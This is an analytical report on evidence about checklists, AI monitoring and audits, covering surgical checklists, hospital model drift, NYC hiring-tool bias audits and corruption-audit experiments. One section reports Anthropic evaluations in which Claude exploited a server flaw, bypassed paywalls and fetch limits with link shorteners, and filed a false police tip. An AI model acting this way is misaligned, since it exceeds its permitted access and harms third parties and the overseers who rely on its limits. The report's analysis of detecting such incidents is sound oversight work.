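The best evidence on checklists comes from surgery. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser et al., 2009) studied a 19-item World Health Organization (WHO) checklist at eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle and London to Ifakara in Tanzania. The surgical team stops before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room, and confirms the items aloud. Before the incision, everyone confirms the patient's identity and the procedure, and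 the surgeon goes over what could go wrong.

The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals adopted the checklist and 3,955 afterwards, in the same operating rooms. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and major complications from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent.

The researchers also tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics within an hour before the incision. Results from individual hospitals suggest that the list worked in more than one way, or that something else changed too. At one hospital, the share of patients who got antibiotics on time rose from 30 to 96 per cent, and infections at the site of surgery fell from 20.5 to 3.6 per cent. There the list probably helped to correct a dangerous omission. But another hospital carried out all six steps for 94 per cent of patients both before and after the list was introduced, and its complication rate still fell from 11.6 to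 7.0 per cent.

Better teamwork might explain the second hospital's result, since the list also required introductions and briefings. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew researchers were studying them (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the room did not explain the improvement, but staff without an observer could still have known about the study. The study had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist.

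Besides the checklist, each hospital had a local project leader, support from its managers and information about its own weaknesses. The lead researchers supplied a training video, held a conference call with each local team and visited every site.

### Why Ontario got a different result

Ontario provided a larger test under ordinary conditions. From July 2010, its health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations at 101 hospitals during three-month periods before and after each hospital introduced a checklist.

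| | Eight hospitals (2009) | Ontario (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| Introduction | Local leaders, training and visits from researchers | Public reporting, no required team training |

The change in deaths in Ontario could be due to chance, because the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 20 per cent fall in the odds of death to a 3 per cent rise. A modest benefit is possible, but the data rule out anything close to the near-halving of deaths in the earlier study.

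One explanation is that surgical teams ticked the items without properly carrying them out. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in 92 per cent of operations at first and at least 98 per cent after June 2010, but they compiled these figures themselves. The Hospitalist covered an editorial accompanying the Ontario study, by Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, under the headline *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed a mandatory checklist in only 39 per cent of operations. The odds of death there fell only for patients whose teams had fully completed it. The checklist may not be the cause, because teams may skip items in emergencies, when patients are more likely to die anyway.

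How Ontario introduced the checklist may also have mattered. Nearly all the hospitals ran some kind of education programme, but the province did not require formal team training. According to Urbach and colleagues, the other studies with large effects combined a checklist with extensive training or used a much broader set of checks.

The 2009 study may also have overestimated the checklist's benefit. The hospitals had agreed to take part in a safety study, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the checklist's effect from the effects of other changes. But the Ontario study relied on administrative records, which can miss complications but are unlikely to miss deaths. In an article published by Longwoods, critics of the Ontario study wrote that its method and conclusions troubled them. At least one of these critics had helped introduce the checklist across Canada, so they were not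 neutral.

The two studies do not establish which explanation is right. But the Ontario study shows that an organisation can report near-perfect checklist use without a clear improvement in results. A high completion rate therefore gives an auditor only weak evidence that a checklist works.

Results from a single organisation can mislead as well. Complications fell significantly at six of the Ontario hospitals and rose significantly at three. With 101 hospitals, chance alone would produce about five such changes. If a company has fewer AI incidents in the months after it adopts a checklist, the checklist may not be the reason.

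### Checklists for AI fairness

The evidence on AI checklists is much thinner. For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) worked with 48 practitioners to design a fairness checklist. They concluded that a checklist could turn improvised efforts into a regular process and strengthen the position of employees who raise fairness concerns. They also warned that teams may misuse a checklist that does not fit their needs, and that its success may depend on the organisation's culture. The study recorded what practitioners wanted and worried about, but did not measure whether a checklist makes AI systems fairer.

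Surgical checklists are also often easier to verify than AI checklists. Everyone in an operating room can see whether the device that measures blood oxygen is on the patient and working. Ticking "The model is fair to older patients" requires a judgement that colleagues may dispute and cannot check at a glance.

The hospital could replace that item with a question such as "What was the model's worst result for any age group, and who accepted it?" The team would have to write down a number and a name. An auditor could then repeat the test and ask that person why they accepted the result.

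### Setting up monitoring

A checklist completed before launch cannot detect a problem that starts afterwards. For that, the hospital needs monitoring.

The hospital first has to choose what to measure. The measure closest to the harm is the share of deteriorating patients whom the model flagged in advance. But the hospital can calculate this only after patients have deteriorated, and successful treatment can distort it. If a nurse acts on a warning and the patient stays well, the records may count the warning as a false alarm. The hospital should therefore also track something that changes faster, such as the share of patients whose blood results are missing from the model's input. This would reveal a broken data connection within hours, although it does not measure accuracy.

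Next, the hospital decides how few flagged patients should trigger an alert. Suppose 100 inpatients deteriorate each month and the model flags 80 of them on average. Even if the model does not change, the monthly number will vary by chance, mostly between 72 and 88. If the hospital sets the alert to trigger below 75, it can expect about one false alarm a year. Lowering the limit to 70 would reduce that to about one every 14 years, but the hospital would notice a real decline later. The choice depends on how much harm a late alert would do and how many false alarms staff will tolerate before they start to ignore them.

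The hospital should name a doctor and a deputy to respond to alerts, set a deadline for their response, and give them the authority to switch the model off. If alerts go to a shared inbox instead, everyone may assume that someone else is dealing with them. The hospital also needs a plan for what nurses will do while the model is off.

Finally, the hospital tests whether the alert reaches the named doctor, including at a weekend. Staff can take a month of old records, delete some of the model's warnings and feed the altered records into the monitoring software. Without this test, the hospital cannot tell whether a year with no alerts means that the model is working or that the monitoring has failed.

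### Drift between two audits

Drift is a change in a system's performance as the conditions of use move away from those in which developers built and tested it. Healthcare Dive notes that hospitals need to keep monitoring AI products because the products can perform worse when their environment changes. New treatments, different patients or changes in how doctors record symptoms could cause this decline.

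Suppose auditors examine the model in January and find that it flags 80 per cent of deteriorating patients. From February, the share falls by two percentage points a month. The hospital has set its limit at 70:

| End of month | Average share flagged that month | Extra patients missed since the audit | Chance that an alert has gone off |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 76% | 6 | 9% |
| April | 74% | 12 | 23% |
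| May | 72% | 20 | 45% |
| June | 70% | 30 | 70% |
| July | 68% | 42 | 89% |
| December | 58% | 132 | Almost 100% |

With only a yearly audit, the hospital would miss about 132 extra patients before the auditors returned. With monitoring, it would probably get an alert by the end of June, after missing about 30 extra patients. A limit of 75 would give it about a three in four chance of an alert by the end of April, after missing about 12, but would also cause more false alarms.

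A serious decline in one group can also have little effect on the average. Suppose 10 of the 100 patients belong to one ethnic group, and the model flags five of them instead of eight. The share flagged in that group drops from 80 to 50 per cent, but the total falls only from 80 to 77, so neither limit is likely to trigger an alert that month. The hospital could monitor the group separately, but with ten cases a month it would need to combine several months of data to distinguish a decline from chance.

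### How US hospitals check their models

Many real hospitals use models like this one. Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US acute-care hospitals and found that about 65 per cent used predictive models (McDill, 2025, *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools*). Of those hospitals, 61 per cent had tested the models for accuracy on their own data, and 44 per cent had tested them locally for bias.

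Local tests matter because most hospitals use models that someone else built. Nong points out that hospitals with fewer resources often buy products designed for patients who may be very different from their own. These hospitals were also less likely to test what they bought. Hospitals that used models to predict risks for inpatients were the most likely to test them, while those that used models to follow up outpatients or automate billing tested less often, perhaps because they considered the risk lower.

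Newer federal figures seem to show a big improvement, but much of it comes from a different way of counting. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that 82 per cent of hospitals with predictive AI evaluated it for accuracy in 2024, and 74 per cent for bias. These figures include hospitals that checked only a few of their models. Counted the same way, the 2023 figures were already 80 and 73 per cent. The 61 and 44 per cent in the earlier analysis are much closer to the share of hospitals that checked most or all of their models:

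| What hospitals checked | Most or all models, 2023 | Most or all models, 2024 | At least some models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 82% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% | 74% |
| Performance after introduction | Not asked | 58% | 79% |

Hospitals have therefore become more thorough, but the share that does any checking has hardly changed. The last row, which matters most for monitoring between audits, shows that in 2024 about two in five hospitals with predictive AI could not report that they had checked most of their models after introducing them. This includes 18 per cent that did not know whether they had done any such checks, even though the respondent was usually the chief information officer.

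About half of the hospitals responded to the 2024 survey, and they assessed themselves. The figures also do not show how good the checks were or whether anyone acted on the results. A hospital that looked at its model once after launch counts the same as one that measures it every week.

### Who finds the failures that become public

Organisations rarely find publicly known AI failures through their own monitoring. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined 480 incidents from a public database and found that internal monitoring had detected 24, or 5 per cent. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and court cases revealed the rest.

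The 5 per cent figure suggests that a company should not treat its own alerts as a complete record of what went wrong, and should also have a way to learn from complaints and news reports. Monitoring may catch more than 5 per cent of failures, however, because a fault that a company notices and fixes quietly may never enter the database.

Mumtaz and colleagues also found signs that companies had complied with the EU AI Act's monitoring duty in 87.5 per cent of the incidents found internally, against 5.3 per cent of the others. This difference is much less informative than it looks, because the researchers judged compliance partly by how an incident came to light, so incidents found by monitoring were bound to score better. They also included incidents from as early as 2020, four years before the EU adopted the Act.

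### What Anthropic found in its logs, and when

Even a company with detailed records can find problems late. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described actions its Claude models should not have taken on real websites. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It had also used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

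In one case, reported in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police learned of this 81 days later, on 7 October, when Anthropic told them.

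Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, cites a report that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip. If so, most of the delay came before the discovery, and Anthropic then took less than three weeks to report the problem. The tip did little harm, but for reasons outside Anthropic's control. It was marked as spam and never forwarded to the police, who found it in the site's records.

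An earlier investigation shows how a log search can miss things. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns hacking tests in which Claude broke into real systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and disclosed three incidents in July.

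In August, Anthropic's staff were gathering material for an outside review by METR when they found a set of transcripts that the company's own search had missed. The transcripts included a fourth incident, from January, so the company had held the evidence for about seven months before anyone noticed it.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software first flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2 per cent, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

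Finding all four known incidents is encouraging but weak evidence that the search would find others. By the rule for clean samples, a search that misses up to 53 per cent of incidents could still plausibly find all four. That figure also assumes the known incidents are typical, but they may be the easiest to find. Anthropic could get better evidence by planting a larger number of realistic incidents among the transcripts.

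A search of past logs also cannot prevent the actions it finds. According to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026), Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after the October report. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a real-time classifier that blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human if a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access.

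This is a better control for the hacking incidents, but it might not have stopped the false police tip. Claude was supposed to visit real web pages in that task, so its internet access was expected. Anthropic would have needed a separate rule, such as requiring human approval before Claude submits a form to a public authority.

### What an auditor should check

An auditor examining a monitoring system should first check what it covers. At the hospital, this means comparing the list of monitored models with another source, such as purchase records or the software doctors use.

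The auditor should then ask what harm each measure is supposed to detect, who set the limit and, especially, how the limit has changed over time. If the hospital lowered its limit from 75 to 70 after two alerts, it may have had a good reason, such as evidence that both were false alarms, or the project team may have wanted fewer awkward questions. The auditor should look for a written reason and check whether someone outside the team approved the change.

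The auditor can check whether people respond to alerts by following a random sample of past alerts to their outcomes. The records should show when the problem began, when the alert went off, when someone responded and when the hospital told anyone affected. These dates help locate the cause of a delay. For example, a hospital that detects problems quickly but leaves alerts unread for three weeks needs to change its staffing rather than its software.

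If there are few or no alerts, the auditor can plant some failures. The number planted matters too, because a system that catches all 20 planted failures could still miss up to 14 per cent of failures of that kind. The auditor should also vary the planted cases, because a system that detects missing blood results may not detect wrong ones.

Monitoring software can fail, so the auditor should check that a failure triggers an alert and that nobody on the project team can turn the software off without leaving a record. The hospital also has to keep its logs long enough to investigate problems that are discovered late. If it deletes them after 90 days, the relevant logs will be gone when a problem comes to light seven months later, as the fourth Anthropic incident did.

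Internal auditors can advise on monitoring limits, but they should not set them or respond to alerts, because then they could not audit the monitoring independently.

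## Whether audits change what organisations do

An auditor may find that a hospital leaves its alerts unread for three weeks, but patients benefit only if the hospital changes something. People who say an audit "worked" may mean that it took place, that it found problems, that the organisation fixed them, or that people are better off.

Suppose 100 employers use hiring tools that wrongly reject suitable applicants. If 60 of them commission an audit, the auditors find the fault in half of those tools, and half of the employers who learn of a fault fix it, then 15 tools improve. If more skilled auditors found every fault, 30 tools would improve. If a regulator also made every audited employer act on the findings, 60 would improve, but the other 40 employers would still not know that their tools were faulty.

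This calculation leaves out employers who improve or drop a tool because they expect an audit. It also doesn't measure whether applicants benefit, and they gain nothing from a better tool if recruiters ignore its scores. Research on AI audits mostly covers whether audits take place and what they find, because counting published reports is easier than tracking what happens to rejected applicants.

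### The companies named in Gender Shades

The strongest evidence that an AI audit led companies to fix a problem comes from face analysis. *Gender Shades*, by Buolamwini and Gebru, tested how often products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) got a person's gender wrong. It used photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

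In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) reported how the same products performed in August 2018. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

| Company | Error rate on darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
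| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Their overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, with the biggest improvement for darker-skinned women. Amazon and Kairos still had error rates for darker-skinned women similar to those of the named companies before the audit.

This was not an experiment, and nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos the first time, so their products may have been improving too. But coincidence is unlikely to explain why all three named companies improved quickly, and most of all for the group on which they had done worst in the audit. It is more doubtful that the products improved as much in ordinary use, since the second test used the same photographs and the companies knew what kind of test to expect.

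The audit's design probably explains much of its effect. The researchers used services that were open to customers, so they did not need the companies' cooperation. They tested competitors on the same photographs and named them, so any buyer could see which was worst. An internal audit could have found the same errors, but customers and journalists would not have heard about them. The result is weak evidence that confidential audits change what companies do, because the pressure would have to come from the board instead of from publicity.

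It is also unclear how much people benefited. Fewer errors help people whom a product would have misclassified, but more accurate face analysis can also make unwelcome surveillance more effective. In June 2020 IBM gave up general-purpose face recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped supplying it to US police, at least for a time. These decisions went much further than correcting error rates, but they came during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, so they cannot be attributed to the audit alone.

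### How many employers publish audits in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers to publish bias audits of their automated hiring tools, is a test case for mandatory audits. Employers must commission a new audit every year and notify candidates, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

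The law covers fewer tools than this suggests. Under the department's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers could buy the same software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices in late 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, about as long as a determined applicant might. The researchers counted 18 audit reports, including two that employers supplied by email, and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit.

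The roughly 95 per cent of employers without a published audit did not necessarily break the law. An employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may have kept its audit private. The researchers call this "null compliance", because outsiders cannot distinguish an employer that broke the law from one that had no duty under it. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample also came largely from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses.

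Publishing an audit can be a greater financial risk than paying the fine for not publishing it. At $1,500 a day, one violation costs at most $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published audit with a bad result would help the plaintiffs. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covers and then declined to publish the audit. One employer removed from its website a report that showed impact ratios below 0.8. The researchers could not establish why, and the employer may have stopped using the tool.

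This could explain why only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, although auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line. If employers publish mainly good results, the public record will make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

### What the published audits can reveal

For a larger study, *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit under the law that they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53 per cent of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8.

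This is compatible with the earlier figure of 9 in 386. Each report in that study contained almost 30 ratios on average, for sexes, ethnic groups and combinations of the two, so a small share of low ratios can affect many audits. The audits do sometimes find possible problems, but some of the low ratios will be due to chance.

Missing data makes the results even harder to interpret. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and auditors left them out of the ratios. Suppose a tool passed 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.8, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 27 per cent (40 of 150) and the ratio 0.53. If it passed them all, the rate would be 60 per cent (90 of 150) and the ratio 1.2.

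In general, if the tool selects *s* of the *n* known members of a group and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between these limits:

*s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*)

Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation wherever an audit gave the number of unknown applicants. In the worst case, where every unknown applicant belongs to the same group, the ratio fell below 0.8 in 70 per cent of cases. If unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure would be 28 per cent. Both figures show that a ratio just above 0.8 is poor evidence of fairness when the race or sex of many applicants is unknown, but neither is an estimate of how many tools discriminate.

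The law also lets auditors combine data from several employers and several kinds of job. Suppose a tool passes 40 of every 100 white applicants for each of two jobs. It passes 20 of 100 Black applicants for the first job and 60 of 100 for the second. Across both jobs, the tool passes 40 per cent of each group, so the ratio of their pass rates is 1, although it is only 0.5 for the first job. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reported on a Stanford study that found tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

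A few audits had almost no connection with real applicants. Auditors may use "test data" when there is too little real data, and about one in six reports did so. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the scores contained no information about how the tool treats anyone.

Tools are also hard to follow from one year to the next. Gerchick and colleagues found a matching 2024 report for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers posted the new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. Most audits did not identify the job the employer used the tool for. If a ratio improved, readers often could not tell whether the employer had fixed the tool, changed its use or chosen different data.

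### What auditors saw their clients do

For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. Getting data was one of the auditors' biggest problems. The law places duties on employers, but the tools' vendors usually hold the data and have no duty to hand it over. One auditor described having to be aggressive with a vendor to get the data for an audit.

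Some clients had no demographic data to give auditors. One had never recorded applicants' gender and assumed that half were women, because about half of the US population is. Others did not collect data on gender or ethnicity and concluded that their tool could not be biased. The rules forbid auditors from guessing applicants' race or sex, but interviewees said some auditors did so anyway, often from names. One auditor pointed out that the city's guidance barely mentioned how to choose the data, so a dishonest auditor could easily pick records that gave excellent results.

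Independence was a problem too. Some employers carried out early audits themselves and argued that another department counted as an independent auditor. Many interviewees had audited companies they already had a relationship with.

Even so, some audits seem to have changed how clients behaved. One auditor said clients who had been "frugal" with data gave full access once the first results suggested a problem. Another said clients went through denial and despair before they accepted the result. A third thought a document about the system helped other staff see that they were entitled to a say in how the company used AI.

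These accounts suggest how an audit might do good inside a company, but they are weak evidence that it does. Many of the interviewees sell audits or related advice, so they have an interest in believing their work helps. The researchers did not interview the clients or measure whether the tools treated applicants more fairly afterwards. They concluded that the law had fallen far short of its goal of protecting job applicants.

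Some employers responded by giving up the tools. One told Wright and colleagues that it used them for jobs elsewhere but not in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reported that some employers avoided the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. Whether applicants gained depends on whether the human recruiters who replaced the tools were fairer, and the law does not require anyone to check that.

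### Why the city found so few violations

The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but applicants can hardly complain about a missing audit if they don't know that the employer uses a tool the law covers. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, reviewed the department's first two years of enforcement and concluded that the enforcement was ineffective.

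According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), state auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's telephone hotline, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible problems. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when it decided whether companies had broken the law.

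The department found one problem where state auditors found 17, much as the back-checks in Gujarat found far more than the first checks. This suggests that the department's low count was a poor guide to how many employers complied. However, the state auditors called their findings potential violations, so some of the 17 may not have been real.

The Comptroller's review was itself an audit, and the department agreed to carry out most of its recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, ask employers to demonstrate their tools. This agreement does not guarantee that the department will act. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reported on a follow-up to another state audit, which examined how the city government manages its own AI. Three years after that audit, the city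 had only partly implemented the recommendations.

The department now has more capacity to act. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), an alert from a law firm, describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a commissioner who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. If the department finds more violations in the next few years, the reason may be closer inspection rather than worse behaviour by employers.

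Unlike New York, Connecticut and Illinois regulate AI in employment without requiring audits. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) explains that a Connecticut law taking effect in October 2027 will require employers to notify applicants about AI tools, and that courts there may consider an employer's bias testing as evidence in a discrimination case. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, which gives them a reason to test and fix their tools.

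### Yearly audits of the largest online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act avoids some of the problems in New York. The European Commission designates the platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and each must pay for an independent audit every year. Because the Commission publishes the list, anyone can see which companies must be audited, and a missing report is a clear sign of a problem.

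The Act also requires companies to respond to what auditors find. If the auditors' opinion is not fully positive, they must recommend changes. The company then has a month to set out in writing what it will do and to justify any decision not to follow a recommendation. It must publish the audit and its response, although it may remove confidential information. The Commission can fine companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act.

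The first reports came out in late 2024. They can show which duties a company failed to meet and what it promised to change, which is more than New York's audits can show. It is harder to tell whether they led to enforcement. The published audits did not start the case in which the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 over its blue ticks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The Commission opened that case in December 2023 and published preliminary findings in July 2024, before the first audit reports were public.

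The reports also do not establish that users are better off. A platform might write the missing risk assessment its auditor asked for without changing what it recommends to users. To find out whether users benefited, researchers would have to compare their experience before and after the audit, and account for everything else the platform changed in the same year.

### Experiments with public spending

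Fields where researchers could choose at random who would be audited offer useful evidence that audits cause changes in behaviour. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied more than 600 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Government auditors normally checked about 4 per cent of such projects. Before construction began, randomly selected villages learned that auditors would definitely check their project.

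Olken measured the result independently of the auditors. Engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate how much material they contained, and the research team worked out what the roads should have cost. Where an audit was not certain, about 28 per cent of reported spending was missing. Making an audit certain reduced that by about eight percentage points, or more than a quarter. Inviting more villagers to take part in monitoring had little effect on average.

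The audits also led project officials to give more jobs to their own relatives, perhaps because auditors could detect missing materials more easily than favouritism. An AI developer might likewise improve the figures its auditors check while problems move to areas they don't check.

Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, studied Brazil, where the federal government chose municipalities for audit by public lottery. Because the choice was random, they could compare municipalities that had been audited before with similar ones that had not. A past audit reduced later corruption by 8 per cent. The effect is smaller than in Indonesia, where the eight-point fall was from a starting figure of 28. But the Brazilian figure measures how officials behaved after an audit was over, which the Indonesian figure does not.

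A past audit in Brazil also made later legal action against corruption 20 per cent more likely. The researchers estimated that most of the fall in corruption came from officials' fear of legal and other penalties, and little from fear of losing votes. This supports the view that publishing findings works best when someone can act on them.

Both studies concern government auditors, public money and offences that people already recognised as wrong. Auditors can also measure gravel more easily than fairness. Few AI auditors can expect a prosecutor to take up their findings, and AI companies often disagree with auditors about whether a result is a problem. The size of these effects therefore cannot predict what an AI audit will achieve.

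The Indonesian design is most relevant to AI audits that check something just as concrete. The retailer from the earlier example could tell its recruiters that auditors will certainly examine some of their rejections, without revealing which ones. That might improve the recruiters' work before the auditors arrive. The same warning would have less effect on a model's developers, who may not know that their model is unfair and so would not know to correct it.

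### Internal audit and misconduct by managers

These experiments involved external auditors. The evidence on internal audit is weaker because companies choose their own auditors, and researchers cannot easily assign good and bad ones at random. Ege (2015), in *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?*, used confidential survey data from the Institute of Internal Auditors to rate internal audit functions at US companies on qualities such as competence and independence.

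Ege found that companies with better internal audit were less likely to have known cases of misconduct by managers, even after accounting for the quality of the board, its audit committee and the external auditor. These adjustments weaken, but do not rule out, the explanation that well-run companies tend to have both good internal auditors and less misconduct. A board therefore cannot use the study to estimate how much misconduct it would prevent by hiring better internal auditors.

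Known misconduct is also an imperfect measure. Good internal auditors might uncover offences that would otherwise stay hidden, which would make their company look worse and could lead the study to understate the benefit. But a company might also deal with a problem quietly before anyone outside heard of it.

How well this applies to AI also depends on the kind of wrongdoing. Much of the misconduct in this research involves financial reporting, which internal auditors have long known how to check. An internal auditor may spot a manager who hides a loss but miss a model that performs worse for older patients. The finding best supports using internal audit to check whether managers follow the company's AI rules and report honestly to the board.

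### How few AI audits lead to consequences

*AI Auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) compared audits by academics, journalists, civil society groups, regulators, law firms and companies, and found that only some led to accountability. An academic audit can be careful and original and still have no effect if the researchers publish it and move on. A journalist or campaign group is more likely to keep pressing the company, and a regulator can order it to act.

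The available tools show a similar imbalance. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues collected 390 AI audit tools, from software to written frameworks, and interviewed 35 practitioners at 24 organisations. Many tools helped auditors evaluate systems or manage standards. Far fewer helped them discover harms, communicate results or campaign for changes afterwards. The researchers classed 45 as tools for discovering harms, such as incident databases and reporting forms.

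Auditors need special software to test thousands of outputs but not to write to a regulator, so a shortage of tools does not prove that audits lack consequences. The sample also consisted mostly of English-language tools from Western organisations. Stronger evidence comes from practitioners, who said the tools often did too little to help them hold anyone accountable. This matches the earlier survey, in which 80 per cent of AI auditors had recommended changes that nobody made.

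Whoever commissions an audit can use the contract or audit plan to specify who must respond to the findings, by what date, and who will be told if they don't. An organisation that refuses these terms before the audit is unlikely to accept them after a bad result.

### The charge of audit washing

Critics of audit washing argue that a weak audit can be worse than none because it can leave the system no better while reassuring buyers who might otherwise have stayed suspicious and asked questions.

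New York's bias audits contain several possible examples. One vendor claimed that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias, although the published version apparently omitted the number of applicants in each group. Another audit, which relied entirely on test data, rated results green, yellow or red on a dashboard, and all of them were green. One auditor gave "pass" verdicts in audits that lacked demographic data for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a client on anything.

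The danger is greater if an audit brings legal benefits. Goodman and Trehu (2023) note in *Algorithmic Auditing* that audits can be a condition for immunity from liability. A company that bought a lenient audit could then harm people and use the audit to avoid paying them, leaving the victims worse off than if there had been no audit. Ojewale and colleagues also warn that internal audits can rule out remedies such as abolishing a system. An auditor asked only how to improve a tool may never consider whether the company should use it.

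Defenders of weak audits reply that the audits can improve. One expert interviewed by Groves and colleagues compared New York's law to a first pancake, which always comes out badly but has to be made before the better ones. The law created a market for auditors and a public record where there had been none. Without it, Gerchick and colleagues would have had no audits to collect, and legislators elsewhere would know less about which mistakes to avoid.

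Many of the faults also have practical remedies. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to a public register, keep old audits available, and identify the version of the tool and the period the data covers. Jin and colleagues want standards to specify the minimum that an auditor must test, and recommend checking a standard's results against its writers' goals.

These changes would make audits easier to find and harder to fake, but they would not make an employer fix a biased tool. In the example of 100 employers, a perfect register could raise audits from 60 to 100. If auditors still found half the faults and employers still fixed half of those, the number of improved tools would rise only from 15 to 25. The reply to the critics is therefore convincing only if reform also covers what happens after a bad result.

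An audit's value also depends on what it replaces. A weak audit of a tool that nobody would otherwise have examined may do some good, as long as its readers know its limits. The same audit does harm if a regulator accepts it in place of an inspection, or if a company uses it to turn away researchers who want to run better tests.

The hardest problem is getting companies to publish bad results. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body protects employers from liability for results they publish under a local law. Such protection would encourage employers to publish, but a broad version would create the immunity that critics fear. A narrower rule could protect only employers that publish the full results, fix the problem by a set deadline and have someone independent confirm the fix. Applicants whom the tool had already rejected unfairly should still be able to sue, even though that would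 leave employers with some reason not to publish.

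## Audits compared with oversight committees

An oversight committee, also called an algorithm review board, steering committee or ethics board, can sometimes stop a harmful system, while auditors usually cannot. There is only weak evidence for ranking committees above audits, as some recent studies do, partly because the two do different jobs.

### Deciding and checking

Suppose the hospital from the earlier example has not yet signed the contract for the model that predicts which inpatients will deteriorate. Its oversight committee meets the project team in March, while the hospital can still change or drop the project cheaply. The committee approves the purchase on three conditions: the team must test the model on the hospital's own patients, name a doctor who can switch it off, and report back in June.

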